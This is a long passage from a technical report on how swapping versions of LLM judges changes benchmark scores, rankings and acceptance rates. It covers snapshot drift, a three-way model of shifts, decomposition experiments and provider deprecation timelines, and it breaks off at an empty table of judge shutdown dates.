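The change of judge in these video tests was easy to miss because the judge's name in the script stayed the same. Dated snapshots make the change visible, but they don't make scores from different snapshots comparable. Zhang and colleagues, who built VMCBench, measured this with two snapshots of GPT-4o from May and August 2024.

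Both snapshots of the judge used the same prompt to grade the same answers from 12 models to MM-Vet's questions. They ranked the models identically, but the August snapshot gave scores that were "consistently 6% higher".

This is the cleanest of the three experiments because Zhang and colleagues explicitly kept the answers fixed. They also found a likely cause. The August snapshot tended to give nearly correct answers 1.0, while the May snapshot tended to give them 0.9. In one example, the question is "How many birds are there?" and the reference answer is 6. The model answered that there were six birds on a branch, and added that their different sizes and colours suggested different species. The May snapshot scored this 0.9 and the August snapshot 1.0.

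The other five examples follow the same pattern. Each answer agrees with the reference, but most also add a sentence or phrase of description. MM-Vet's grading prompt doesn't cover such additions, so neither score is plainly wrong.

"6% higher" could mean six percentage points or 6% of the original score. For a model that scored 50 with the May snapshot, the first reading gives 56 and the second gives 53. The reported cause makes it possible to test the two readings. If the August snapshot raised a share $f$ of the answers from 0.9 to 1.0 and changed nothing else, a model's total would rise by

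$$\Delta = 0.1f$$

A rise of six points needs $f = 0.6$, so 131 of the 218 answers would have to go from 0.9 to 1.0. With the May snapshot, those answers alone would have given the model $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, or 54 out of 100, so any model that started below 54 couldn't have gained six points this way. Many models do score lower. Of the 14 MM-Vet scores that Xu and colleagues list in SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5, 11 are below 54.

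The second reading, 6% of the original score, fits the cause better. A model that started at 40 would gain 2.4 points, which needs about 52 answers to go from 0.9 to 1.0. This reading is therefore more likely, unless the August snapshot also gave higher scores to answers that were further from correct.

Even the smaller figure is much larger than the run-to-run variation of 0.2 points in MM-Vet v2. A developer could report a very stable score from the May snapshot that is still a few points below the score of an equally capable model judged by the August snapshot.

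### A lower score under the same model name

A report from one MM-Vet user suggests that scores can move even when the judge has a dated name, which is supposed to rule out a change of model. In *Score change*, a discussion thread about MM-Vet's online grading service, jh-parking wrote that answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B had received 31.1, the same as the published score, a few weeks earlier, but that the service now gave the same answers about 28.3. A file of another model's answers, supplied with the test, also scored lower than the user expected.

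Someone who knew how the service was set up replied that the judge was gpt-4-0613 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that the Azure version seemed to have had "some problems recently". They recommended OpenAI's own gpt-4-0613 or the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

This is weak evidence that Azure's copy of the model had changed. It comes from one user and one set of answers, with no repeated gradings and no side-by-side test of Azure and OpenAI. The reply also contained no evidence for its diagnosis. The service's grading script could have changed instead, or some calls could have failed.

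The drop is probably too large to be ordinary variation, if MM-Vet's gradings vary about as little as MM-Vet v2's. It amounts to about six full marks over 218 questions. This could happen if the judge marked 61 answers down by 0.1 each, or if the service recorded a zero for six answers that had previously earned full marks.

The second possibility is worth checking because Azure filters both requests and replies. For the LLaVA-Hound paper, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4V through Azure to grade answers about 600 videos, and after filtering they had scores for both answers on only 490. That judge was a different model and took video frames as input, so the rate may differ for MM-Vet's text-only judge. But if a filter blocked a few answers and the script counted them as zeros, the score would fall even if the judge's standards hadn't changed. Anyone with the individual scores could have looked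 for new zeros.

The two recommended remedies would also have had different effects. Grading the same file with the official gpt-4-0613 might have restored the old score and would have directly tested the diagnosis. Switching to GPT-4 Turbo would have introduced a new judge, whose score would not have been comparable with the published 31.1.

### Whether stable rankings make the problem harmless

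Both teams named Zhang found that rankings changed much less than scores when the judge changed. Developers mostly want to know which model is better, and for that purpose the judge's version hardly matters, provided the same version grades every model in the comparison.

Suppose that each version adds a fixed amount to every model's score, $b_1$ for the first version and $b_2$ for the second. If model A has an underlying score of $s_A$ and model B one of $s_B$, and each faces a different version, the gap in a table is

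$$(s_A + b_1) - (s_B + b_2) = (s_A - s_B) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

$b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same and cancel out when one judge version produces both scores, but when two versions are used, the full difference between the judges goes into the comparison. A perfect rank correlation between the versions doesn't remove this difference, because it describes how each version orders a complete set of models, and a mixed table doesn't contain a complete set from either version.

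The LLaVA-Hound results show that mixing scores from different judge versions can reverse a ranking. LLaVA-Hound-DPO ranked first and Video-LLaVA fifth under every version. But Video-LLaVA averaged 71.02 under the March version and LLaVA-Hound-DPO averaged 70.75 under the June version, so a table with those two scores would put Video-LLaVA ahead. Chat-UniVi, in last place, would also beat second-placed LLaVA-Hound-SFT if the March version graded Chat-UniVi and either later version graded LLaVA-Hound-SFT.

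A developer can make the same mistake with a single model. Suppose a team graded one checkpoint on 15 February 2024 and the next on 16 February, using the alias both times, and the two checkpoints gave identical answers. If the change of judge shifted scores as much as it did for FreeVA's 13B model, the second checkpoint would score 2.6 points higher on MSVD-QA and 2.9 points lower on ActivityNet-QA. The team might conclude that the latest training had helped with one kind of video and hurt with another.

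Grading all the models' answers again with one version of the judge solves this problem, but the developer needs the rivals' answers, and papers usually publish only scores. Zhang and colleagues had to run the other five models in the LLaVA-Hound table themselves, which they could do because those models' code and weights were available. For six more models in their main comparison, they copied scores from the original papers and warned readers to be careful with them.

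One of those models, VLM-RLAIF, has a published score of 76.4 on MSVD-QA. LLaVA-Hound-SFT scored slightly lower with the June version of the judge (75.7), but higher with the November version (81.1) and the March version (85.7). The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which judge produced the 76.4.

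## Three kinds of change when one judge version replaces another

Switching between GPT-3.5 versions changed nearly every video score, and on one collection it also changed the ranking of the models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) treats a shift in score level and a change in ranking as separate faults, and adds a third, in which the new version gives almost every answer the same score. Each fault needs a different response, but the average score can't show which one has occurred.

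### A judge written as a formula

In Zhang and Yang's model, a judge assesses an answer on several criteria, weighs the assessments against each other, and turns the total into a score. For version $v$ of the judge and answer $x$,

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of assessments, such as one for accuracy and one for detail, and $w_v$ is the list of weights. The product $w_v^\top z(x)$ is the weighted sum of the assessments. The number $b_v$ makes the judge more lenient or stricter with every answer, and the function $g_v$ converts the total to the judge's scale, with higher totals giving higher scores.

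Suppose an old version grades five answers about a photograph. It weights accuracy at 0.75 and detail at 0.25, with $b = 0$, and uses the total as the score. Answer A, with 9 for accuracy and 5 for detail, gets 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. The last three columns show how a new version might score the same answers.

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Old score | New origin | New order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
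| A | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | | | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

A new origin changes only $b$, here from 0 to 1. A developer who accepts answers that score at least 7 would now accept three instead of two, but subtracting 1 from every score restores the old result.

With a new order, the weights are swapped, so detail counts three times as much as accuracy. Answer E, which is detailed and mostly wrong, goes from last to first. The average is still 6, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the change. No table for converting old scores to new ones can correct this. A sixth answer with 4 for both accuracy and detail would get 4 from the old version, the same as E. The new version would give that answer 4 and E 8, so the table would have to convert an old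 4 to both 4 and 8.

When resolution is lost, $g$ is almost flat. In this example the new score is 6.2 plus a tenth of the total, rounded to a whole number. Totals from 4 to 8 become 6.6 to 7.0, which all round to 7. The average is the same as after the change of origin, but here a correction is useless because better and worse answers now get the same score.

Zhang and Yang prove when a conversion is possible. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive constant $c$, then one increasing function turns every old score into the new one:

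$$h(s) = g_n\left(c\,(g_o^{-1}(s) - b_o) + b_n\right)$$

The subscripts stand for the old and new versions. The function recovers the weighted total from the old score, then applies the new version's settings. If the two versions' weights are not proportional and the answers are varied enough, at least one pair of answers must switch order.

Nobody can observe the assessments or the weights in the formula, so Zhang and Yang infer the kind of change from the scores. The formula assumes that both versions assess an answer identically and differ only in how they use the assessments, which often seems to be false.

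### Three pairs of open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in the grading of research proposals. They used 348 texts based on submissions to machine learning conferences, with soundness scores from human reviewers. They kept the texts and the basic scoring prompt constant. The judges were three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The researchers had fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could change a judge during the study. They wrote down their planned main analyses before collecting the scores.

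One set of 48 proposals included 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, which showed whether a judge could tell them apart. A larger pool had a more ordinary mix, with 220 proposals for most judges and 300 for Mistral.

The open-weight judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some scores would have changed even without a new version. To measure this, Zhang and Yang had each of these judges score the pool twice. They compared the two orders with Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. Identical orders give a $\tau$ of 1. In the example with a new order, six of the ten pairs reverse, so $\tau$ is −0.2.

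The table gives results for the pool, including two closed judges that Zhang and Yang added later. SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

| Change of judge | Average shift | $\tau$, old against new | $\tau$, old run twice | $\tau$, new run twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (uncertain) | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
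| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 SD stricter | 0.66 | not measured | 0.82 |

Qwen's change was mainly a shift in origin. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point, and the shift was nearly the same on the set of 48. It went in the same direction for weak, middling and strong proposals. The order changed only a little more than it did between two runs of the same version.

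Even for Qwen, correcting the average did little for individual scores. The best straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how far each proposal's score moved. But much of that variation was probably noise, which no conversion can predict. The individual shifts had a reliability of only 0.25, where 1 means perfectly repeatable.

Gemma's average score shifted little between versions, but Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the order of the proposals changed, because a judge that only spread its scores more widely could produce it. Better evidence of a change in order is that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 agreed with each other much less than either agreed with itself.

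The new order was also better, as Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. A developer could therefore have a good reason to switch to Gemma 4, but still could not put its scores in the same table as Gemma 3's.

### The judge that gave nearly everything one score

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, so a developer checking only averages would have concluded that the new version was more lenient.

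The model still processed the text of the proposals, and the fault lay in how it turned its explanations into scores. Its written explanations differed between proposals and referred to the text. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which its predecessor had not done.

That step depended on the wording of the prompt. On the set of 48, with the original prompt, Mistral Small 3.2 gave about 90% of the proposals its most common score, whatever the temperature. A paraphrase lowered this to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. The scores were still much less spread out than those of Mistral Small 3.1, which the paraphrase hardly affected.

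The kind of change also depended on the material being judged. Zhang and Yang had the same two versions review 48 short pieces of Python code, half of them with a deliberate bug. Mistral Small 3.2 separated good code from bad about as well as its predecessor and gave its most common score only 31% of the time. It was also 0.79 SD more lenient, so the change on code was mainly one of origin, rather than the loss of resolution seen on proposals. Qwen's clear shift on proposals almost disappeared on code.

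Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30% changed with the new version. This figure is weaker evidence than the 93%, because there are so many ties that the selection depends heavily on how the researchers break them. Their later comparison with repeated runs implies a turnover of about 34%, and the old version changed 38% of its selection when it ran twice. The new version changed under 3% because a fixed rule broke the same ties in the same way, so a judge can look extremely repeatable even when its scores don't distinguish between answers.

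### Whether the newer version simply knew more

A newer model might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. If a difference in knowledge had caused the gap between versions, the shared facts should have closed most of it.

The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, which could have been chance. Lists of irrelevant facts in the same format shrank it by more. Zhang and Yang conclude that the format of the added text mattered more than its content. But the relevant facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified, so better information could still help.

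### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

Developers who use closed judges can still compare two dated snapshots while both are available. Zhang and Yang did this with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, partly to try out a test they recommend running before any change of judge.

GPT-5.5 lowered the average score on the set of 48 from 5.96 to 5.25, a drop of 0.45 SD. It still separated sound proposals from flawed ones well. The shift was larger on the pool of 220, at 0.73 SD. If a score of 6 meant acceptance, the two snapshots gave different verdicts on about a third of the proposals.

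The ranking of the proposals also changed, but less. About 27% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between snapshots, compared with 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5. The new version would have had a modest effect for a developer who wanted only the best proposals, but a large one for a developer who used a fixed pass mark.

Switching to a judge from another model family changed the ranking more than most updates did. In Zhang and Yang's twelve comparisons between families, the median $\tau$ was 0.30. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Agreement between the judges' rankings of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from $\tau = 0.17$ to $\tau = 0.89$.

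### The same conference papers under later versions

A shift in origin matters most when people use a score to make a decision. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) measured its effect on peer review, using submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference that had not yet announced its decisions. Each model received a paper's main text and the official review form, then wrote a review and rated the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as acceptance.

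On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. The two versions disagreed on 95 papers, all of which the older one had accepted. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen also accepted no paper that Gemini 3.8 Flash had rejected.

Run-to-run variation was far too small to explain this. When Guo reran the models on 22 to 24 papers, the verdict changed on one paper for each Opus version, on five for Gemini 3.8 Flash and on three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Gemini changes went in both directions.

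The acceptance rate fell in three of the four Opus updates and rose in the other. On a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, it was 82% with Opus 4.6, 46% with 4.7, 54% with 4.8, 17% with 5 and 12% with 5.5. Human reviewers gave acceptable ratings in 31% of their reviews of those papers, so the oldest version was much more lenient than people and the newest was stricter.

Guo also told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and that they should rate accordingly. Even so, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

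Guo tested whether the order had also changed by asking each model where a paper would stand among all submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. On 57 papers, the answers from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73. On the smaller sample, the correlation between two runs of the same version was 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. In Zhang and Yang's terms, this looks like a large change of origin with a smaller change of order.

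The four-point rating also barely distinguished between papers. Across 20 models, all but two of 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. This resembles Mistral's loss of resolution, but GPT-6.1 Sol could still rank papers when Guo asked for a position from 0 to 100. On 119 papers, its positions correlated at 0.31 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.14 for a third human. A developer whose judge gives nearly everything the same score could try asking it for a finer score before discarding it.

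### Swapping the critiques

One judge version can be stricter than another because it finds more faults in a paper or because it treats the same faults more severely. To separate these, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the reviews, leaving only the critiques. Each version then rated both versions' critiques in a new session, without seeing the papers. The table shows the percentage of 57 papers that received an acceptable rating.

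| Critique written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 25 | 44 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 7 |

Replacing the older critique with the newer one lowers the rate by 25 points when Opus 4.6 does the rating and by 37 when Opus 5.5 does. Guo attributes the average, −31 points of the change, to the critique. The newer version rates the same critiques more generously than the older one, which raises the rate by 19 points for the older critiques and 7 for the newer ones, or 13 on average.

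The remaining part comes from the difference between a version's full review and its rating of its own critique. Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers in its reviews but only 25% from its critiques, a difference of 33 points. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%, a difference of 7. That difference shrank by 26 points between versions. The three parts add up to the whole change:

$$-31 + 13 - 26 = -44$$

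When the smaller sample was included, for a total of 79 papers, the critique accounted for −35 points. For the two Gemini versions, the critique accounted for −51 of −71 points on 24 papers. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, it accounted for only −4 of −25 points.

The newer Opus critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper when rewritten in neutral language, compared with 12 in the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 papers and found support in the text for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. The newer version therefore seems to have found many more real faults, although another model did the checking. Harsh wording also explains part of the critique's effect. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the rater, the effect shrank from −35 points to −24 after the rewriting removed evaluative language.

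The size and even the direction of the parts depend on what the rater is given. When Guo gave the Opus versions both the paper and the critique for 22 papers, the newer version became the harsher rater by 14 points. The critique still had a large effect of −36 points.

These results conflict with the assumption in Zhang and Yang's formula that both versions make the same assessments. Zhang and Yang found similar evidence by having a model compare the explanations for the old and new scores. Where a score had moved by at least a point, the two explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. A conversion formula can adjust for a new version that penalizes the same faults more heavily, but it can't be used to identify the answers with faults that only the new version detects.

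### Whether a newer judge is a better one

Gemma 4's closer match with human soundness scores is a real improvement, but other updates brought no clear gain or made the judge worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on judgments with known human labels. Accuracy in comparing two answers changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The tests could have missed small improvements, since one of the question sets had only 419 examples.

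Yang and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Going from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on that same set from 46.3% to 61.7%, but larger models brought smaller and less regular gains. Stronger judges had less position bias but still had some. MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four MiniMax releases.

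*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports a larger test from web search. Successive models graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and their grades were compared with human grades. The models used two grading methods, UMBRELA, which asks for the grade directly, and EXAM, which has the judge check the passage against a set of questions and derives the grade from the results. The table shows how often the models matched the human grade on the 2019 collection.

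| Change of judge | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

GPT-5 Mini was a much worse judge than GPT-4o Mini with one method and better with the other. The prompt must predate the newer model, and a prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. Variation between runs can't explain such swings. When the researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times with UMBRELA or EXAM at temperature zero, the match rate varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

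A higher match rate can also hide new mistakes. With UMBRELA, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched people more often than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had graded correctly. For the change to GPT-5 Mini, that figure was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades, but the match rate fell by more than a third, so the 28.0% must be a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the cases its predecessor had graded correctly.

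Whether a new judge version looks better or worse can also depend on the measure of quality. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 raised the correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.53. A stricter measure, which also penalizes scores that are too high or too low overall, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. The newer version ordered the essays about as well as the older one but marked them much further below the human scores.

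### Whether a newer judge is a stricter one

A developer's score may fall after an update because the new judge is harsher. In Guo's results, six of 11 steps between consecutive generations lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 points, and none raised it by more than 12. But several steps hardly changed it, and all 11 involved the same task, so the results are only limited evidence that newer judges are generally harsher.

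On the Brazilian exam essays, marked out of 1,000, Sunkavalli's audit found shifts in both directions.

| Change of judge | Average shift in marks | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 more lenient | rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 stricter | fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 stricter | fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 more lenient | rose |
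| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 stricter | unclear |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Two consecutive updates of Claude Sonnet moved the marks in opposite directions, so the effect of a provider's last update is a poor guide to the effect of its next. The judges ran on Amazon's platform, and Sunkavalli couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in how Amazon served them.

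The increased leniency probably explains much of the two increases in agreement. Almost all the judges marked essays lower than people did, so a more lenient version usually came closer to the human level. The 12 judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone could therefore move the average by as much as 219 points without noticing.

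Zhang and Yang's results also contradict a general rule, since Qwen became more lenient and GPT-5.5 stricter on the same kind of proposal. DeepSeek's larger v4-pro model was more lenient than v4-flash by 0.42 SD, although v4-pro is a stronger model, not a later version. In the search study, newer Gemini Flash versions made new mistakes of both kinds. With EXAM, a third of these mistakes came from dismissing slightly relevant passages, and 14% from giving too much credit for a passing mention.

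How strict a judge is also depends on what it is grading, so it makes little sense to call Claude Opus 4.6 lenient or strict without naming the task. In Guo's smaller sample, it accepted far more conference papers than human reviewers did, but it marked Sunkavalli's essays 147 points lower than people did.

### What these studies leave unknown about images and video

All the experiments on versions described so far in this section used text. The judges graded proposals, papers, code, essays, search passages and chatbot answers, and never had to compare an answer with a photograph or a video.

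They are most relevant to text-only judges, whose scores also moved in the earlier tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o versions. But the sizes of the changes can't carry over. Mistral's failure on proposals didn't occur on code, so a judge that works well on essays could fail on image descriptions, or the reverse. Proposals and conference papers also have no answer key, and a short reference answer might limit how far a judge's standards can move. It doesn't always prevent a large shift, though, since video scores dropped by ten points or more even with a reference answer.

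The effect of a new judge version also depends on how many answers the judge grades. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on charts and tables in 24 languages. A script first accepts answers that match the reference, and a text-only GPT-6 Astra judge grades only the rest. If the script accepts 70% of the answers, a new judge can change the total score by at most 30 percentage points, and probably by much less.

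A new version of a vision judge may detect different things in the same picture. In Zhang and Yang's formula, this would change the assessments $z(x)$ before any weights apply. If a new version gives a lower score to an answer that misreads a street sign, it may be stricter about small errors, or it may be the first version able to read the sign. Guo's method could help separate these explanations. Each version would describe the errors it found in an answer, and both versions would then grade from each description. None of these studies tried this with images.

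*OneDayAgent* (2026), which tests an AI agent on long tasks, offers limited evidence that a new judge version can use visual evidence differently. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview was no longer available as the judge, the researchers regraded the same run with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the score fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. Among other differences, the new judge inspected screenshots for blank or missing content and checked that files existed instead of relying on the agent's claims. This was one run of one agent, and the researchers didn't measure how much of the drop came from the screenshot checks.

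*KnowVis* (2026) compares three vision judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, that check generated images against a list of questions. Each judge agreed with people on more than 91% of the questions, and the ranking of ten image generators stayed broadly stable. This is somewhat reassuring about rankings, but the judges were different models, not successive versions of one model. Pass rates can also differ despite high agreement with people. If two judges are each wrong on 9% of questions, one always by passing images and the other always by failing them, their pass rates differ by 18 percentage points.

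## What a developer cannot see, set or keep

Measuring a version shift requires access to both versions of the judge, and the provider of a closed judge controls that access. The provider also decides what outsiders can learn about the model and which settings they can change. Published scores suffer most when the provider shuts a model down. By early December 2026, OpenAI had set a shutdown date for every version of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o that graded the tests in earlier sections, and most of those dates had passed.

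### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the company can examine a closed judge's weights or search its training data. A developer therefore can't check whether the judge saw a test's questions and reference answers during training. If it did, it may grade answers to that test better than answers to new questions, and its agreement with people on that test would overstate how well it grades in general.

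An outsider can look in a judge's replies for signs that it was trained on the test material. Sunkavalli gave judges the first 150 words of essays, compared their continuations with the real text, and found no sign of memorized essays in any of the 22 checks. That makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Changes to the serving platform are also hard to see. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The model names stayed the same. A vision judge could have misread a street sign on 24 September and read it correctly on 26 September, changing the score without any change to the grading script. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but didn't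 say how large the effect was.

In this case OpenAI announced the change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that if a provider says nothing, a falling score could mean that either the tested model or the judge has changed. A promise of fixed weights doesn't rule out a change in the judge's scores, because an image-encoding bug can alter them without changing the weights. Microsoft says that the weights of generally available models on Azure are fixed, and also that security patches don't affect their outputs, but customers can't inspect the platform to confirm this.

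### Settings that newer models reject

Many grading scripts set the temperature to zero to reduce run-to-run variation, but some of the newest closed models no longer allow this. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or top_p (which limits the random draw to the most probable tokens). Google deprecated both settings in July 2026, along with the similar top_k.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a stricter change. The version of its API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request includes any of the three settings. Earlier versions still accept them for older models, but reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, where a developer can ask for consistent grading but can't control how the software draws each token.

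A developer who moves an old test to one of these judges therefore has to change the procedure as well as the model name, calling the judge several times and averaging the scores to even out the variation that temperature zero would have removed.

GPT-6 Astra also withholds log probabilities, from which a developer can calculate how likely each token was. In the earlier example, a judge gave a 4 with probability 0.73 and a 3 with probability 0.27. If the developer could see those probabilities, one call would be enough to calculate the average score:

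$$4 \times 0.73 + 3 \times 0.27 = 3.73$$

Without log probabilities, the developer has to estimate the average score from repeated calls. The standard deviation of one score is $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27} \approx 0.44$, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 20 calls. The one-call method works well only when the judge writes the score first. If the judge reasons first, the probabilities apply only to the score given that particular reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so a developer would still need several calls even with log probabilities.

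OpenAI and Google now offer separate interfaces for short decisions, which may suit simple grading, though switching an existing test to either would change its judge. OpenAI's Decisions API uses GPT-6 Luna to answer up to 400 questions about text and images in one request. Google's Gemini Decision 1 returns yes-or-no, category and rubric decisions, and also accepts video, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements.

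### Blocked answers and data sent for grading

Filters can prevent a judge from grading some answers at all. In the LLaVA-Hound study, for example, GPT-4V's average score of 3.5 out of 5 covers only the 490 of 600 videos that remained after filtering. If every missing answer had scored 1, or every one had scored 5, the average for all 600 would have been

$$\frac{490 \times 3.5 + 110 \times 1}{600} \approx 3.0 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{490 \times 3.5 + 110 \times 5}{600} \approx 3.8$$

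The true figure is probably much closer to 3.5, but the 490 scores aren't enough to establish that. Leaving out blocked answers is harmless only if they are about as good as the rest. Counting them as zeros unfairly lowers the tested model's score because a filter blocked them, and sending them to another judge mixes two standards in one score. The filter can also change, so a later run may leave out different answers.

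A developer who uses a closed judge also has to send the provider the reference answers and rubrics, whereas testing a closed model requires sending only the questions. Patel and colleagues kept 205 GIM problems private, but their panel includes closed judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so all three companies receive the grading material. How long a provider keeps this material and what it may do with it depend on the contract and account settings, and the defaults can change. Since 29 May 2026, OpenAI has kept cached prompts for 24 hours by default, instead of only in memory, for organizations without a zero-data-retention arrangement.

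Terms of use can prevent other teams from repeating a test. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology, only to approved organizations for their internal research. If a team used it to grade answers about microscope images, many readers of its paper couldn't use the same judge.

### New users can lose access first

A provider may close a model to new customers while existing ones can still use it. The original team can then reproduce its own score, but an independent team can't check it.

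On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, to preserve capacity. Microsoft normally closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch, six months before retiring it. It identifies existing customers by subscription, so a new subscription within the same organization doesn't get access. On its cloud platform, Google blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it.

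Sunkavalli lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, in the middle of a study. Its provider restricted it as a legacy model after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it was due to grade the English ones. All 12 requests in a routine check then failed. The study therefore has that judge's results for the Portuguese essays only.

### OpenAI's two notices

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down many models. These included the judges gpt-4-0613, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which were due to be shut down on 23 October, 184 days later. This met the minimum notice period in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which is six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. By November, none of the three judges appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected if they had already been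 shut down.

The second notice was much shorter. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the stated minimum of six months.

OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but it gives no reason for these dates. Three months would be enough for a specialized variant, but OpenAI's examples of those are models for chat, coding and deep research, and it gave the first GPT-4o snapshot, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 six months each. A developer can't treat the stated minimum as a guarantee.

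OpenAI said the April shutdowns would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user replied that this was "simply not a good enough reason", and another considered moving to open models. A third found that the list gave an October date for gpt-4-1106-preview, which had already stopped working in March. OpenAI's August documentation still listed both dates.

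Counted from the dates in their names, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 lasted about 15 months, gpt-4-0613 about 40, and the first GPT-4o snapshot about 29. GPT-4.1 will have lasted about 21 months and GPT-5 about 16. Researchers often cite and compare test scores for longer than these models last.

### Tests that have lost their judges

The table shows when OpenAI's standard API stopped accepting requests for the judges of several multimodal tests, or when it is due to stop.

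| Test or set of scores | Judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
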